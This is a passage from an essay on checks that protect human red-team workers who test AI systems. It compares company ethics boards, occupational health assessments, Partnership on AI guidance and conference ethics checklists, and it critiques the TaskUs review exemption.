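There is an argument for judging review boards by what they do. A developer could publish how many projects its board changed or stopped, and why, since approval would mean little from a board that had approved 60 projects without changing any. Testers could have a way to contact the board without going through a manager. Under the Common Rule, boards may observe the consent process and the research, and they would learn more from watching an hour of testing than from reading a form.

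### Other ways to check a project

Several other checks already exist, and none was designed for red teaming. The table compares who they cover and what power they have.

| Check | Whom it covers | When it happens | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company ethics board | People in projects that the company sends to it | Before a study | Yes, if the company has given it that power |
| Occupational health assessment | Mainly employees, and in the UK others affected by the work | Before and during the work | The employer can, and a regulator may step in |
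| Partnership on AI guidance | Data workers of companies that adopt it | While planning a project | No |
| Conference ethics rules | People who contributed to a submitted paper | After the work | No, but reviewers can reject the paper |

A company board can see confidential plans and act before anyone reads disturbing material, but it can also take a narrow view. Although its chair came from an outside research institution, the TaskUs board exempted the company's study of its moderators from review, on the ground that the researchers were doing a secondary analysis of data without names.

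That reason is weak because Savio and colleagues ran the surveys themselves and gathered the answers purely for research. The analysis was secondary only in the sense that it came later. This looks like the second gap that Kaushik and colleagues describe, in which splitting collection from analysis makes review seem unnecessary. The surveys might have qualified for a different exemption, and the Common Rule may not have applied to TaskUs at all.

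The moderators had reasonable protections as survey participants. They gave written consent, could withdraw without penalty, and were promised that their answers would not affect their jobs. The research team was separate from the managers who ran their work. But the exemption was for a questionnaire. Even in a full review of the study, reviewers might not have considered whether the moderators should look at so much graphic material, which put them at much greater risk than the questions did.

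An occupational health assessment starts from the risk to workers. UK employers must assess dangers to their workers' health, including stress, and dangers to other people affected by their business. US federal law has no general requirement of this kind. A good assessment of a red team would cover hours, subjects, staffing and isolation, whether or not anyone published the results. However, the employer carries out the assessment and can underestimate a hazard that is expensive to reduce. An assessor may also check chairs and screens but overlook guilt about writing abuse.

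Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large AI developers, published guidance in 2022 for companies that buy data work. It recommends paying at least a local living wage, piloting tasks, choosing suitable workers, and giving them clear instructions and an ongoing way to ask questions. Google DeepMind helped test the recommendations, and the pay in *STAR* is consistent with them.

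A small trial would be especially useful in red teaming because it could show how disturbing the output is before a hundred people have to read it. The guidance also applies to contractors, whom other checks tend to miss. But it is voluntary and was written mainly with data labelers in mind. A company could follow all five recommendations, pay a decent wage, and still have someone write hate speech for eight hours a day.

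Conferences can influence academics by refusing to publish their papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist that asks authors who used crowdworkers or human subjects about instructions, pay, risks and ethics approval. The Association for Computational Linguistics has a similar one. Both checklists came into use after the period when only 14 of 703 papers mentioned an ethics board, so reporting has probably improved. But authors can often answer that approval was unnecessary, and the testers have already finished by the time a reviewer questions this.

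Suppose a contractor in Manila spends six hours a day testing a Californian company's video generator for violence. The company's ethics board would hear of her only if the company sent it product tests as well as research. The UK's duty to assess risks would not cover her, and neither would a conference checklist unless somebody wrote a paper. The Partnership on AI guidance might get her a living wage and a contact for concerns. Before she started, nobody would be likely to question the six-hour days unless a board or an assessment covered the company's product tests, including those done through vendors.
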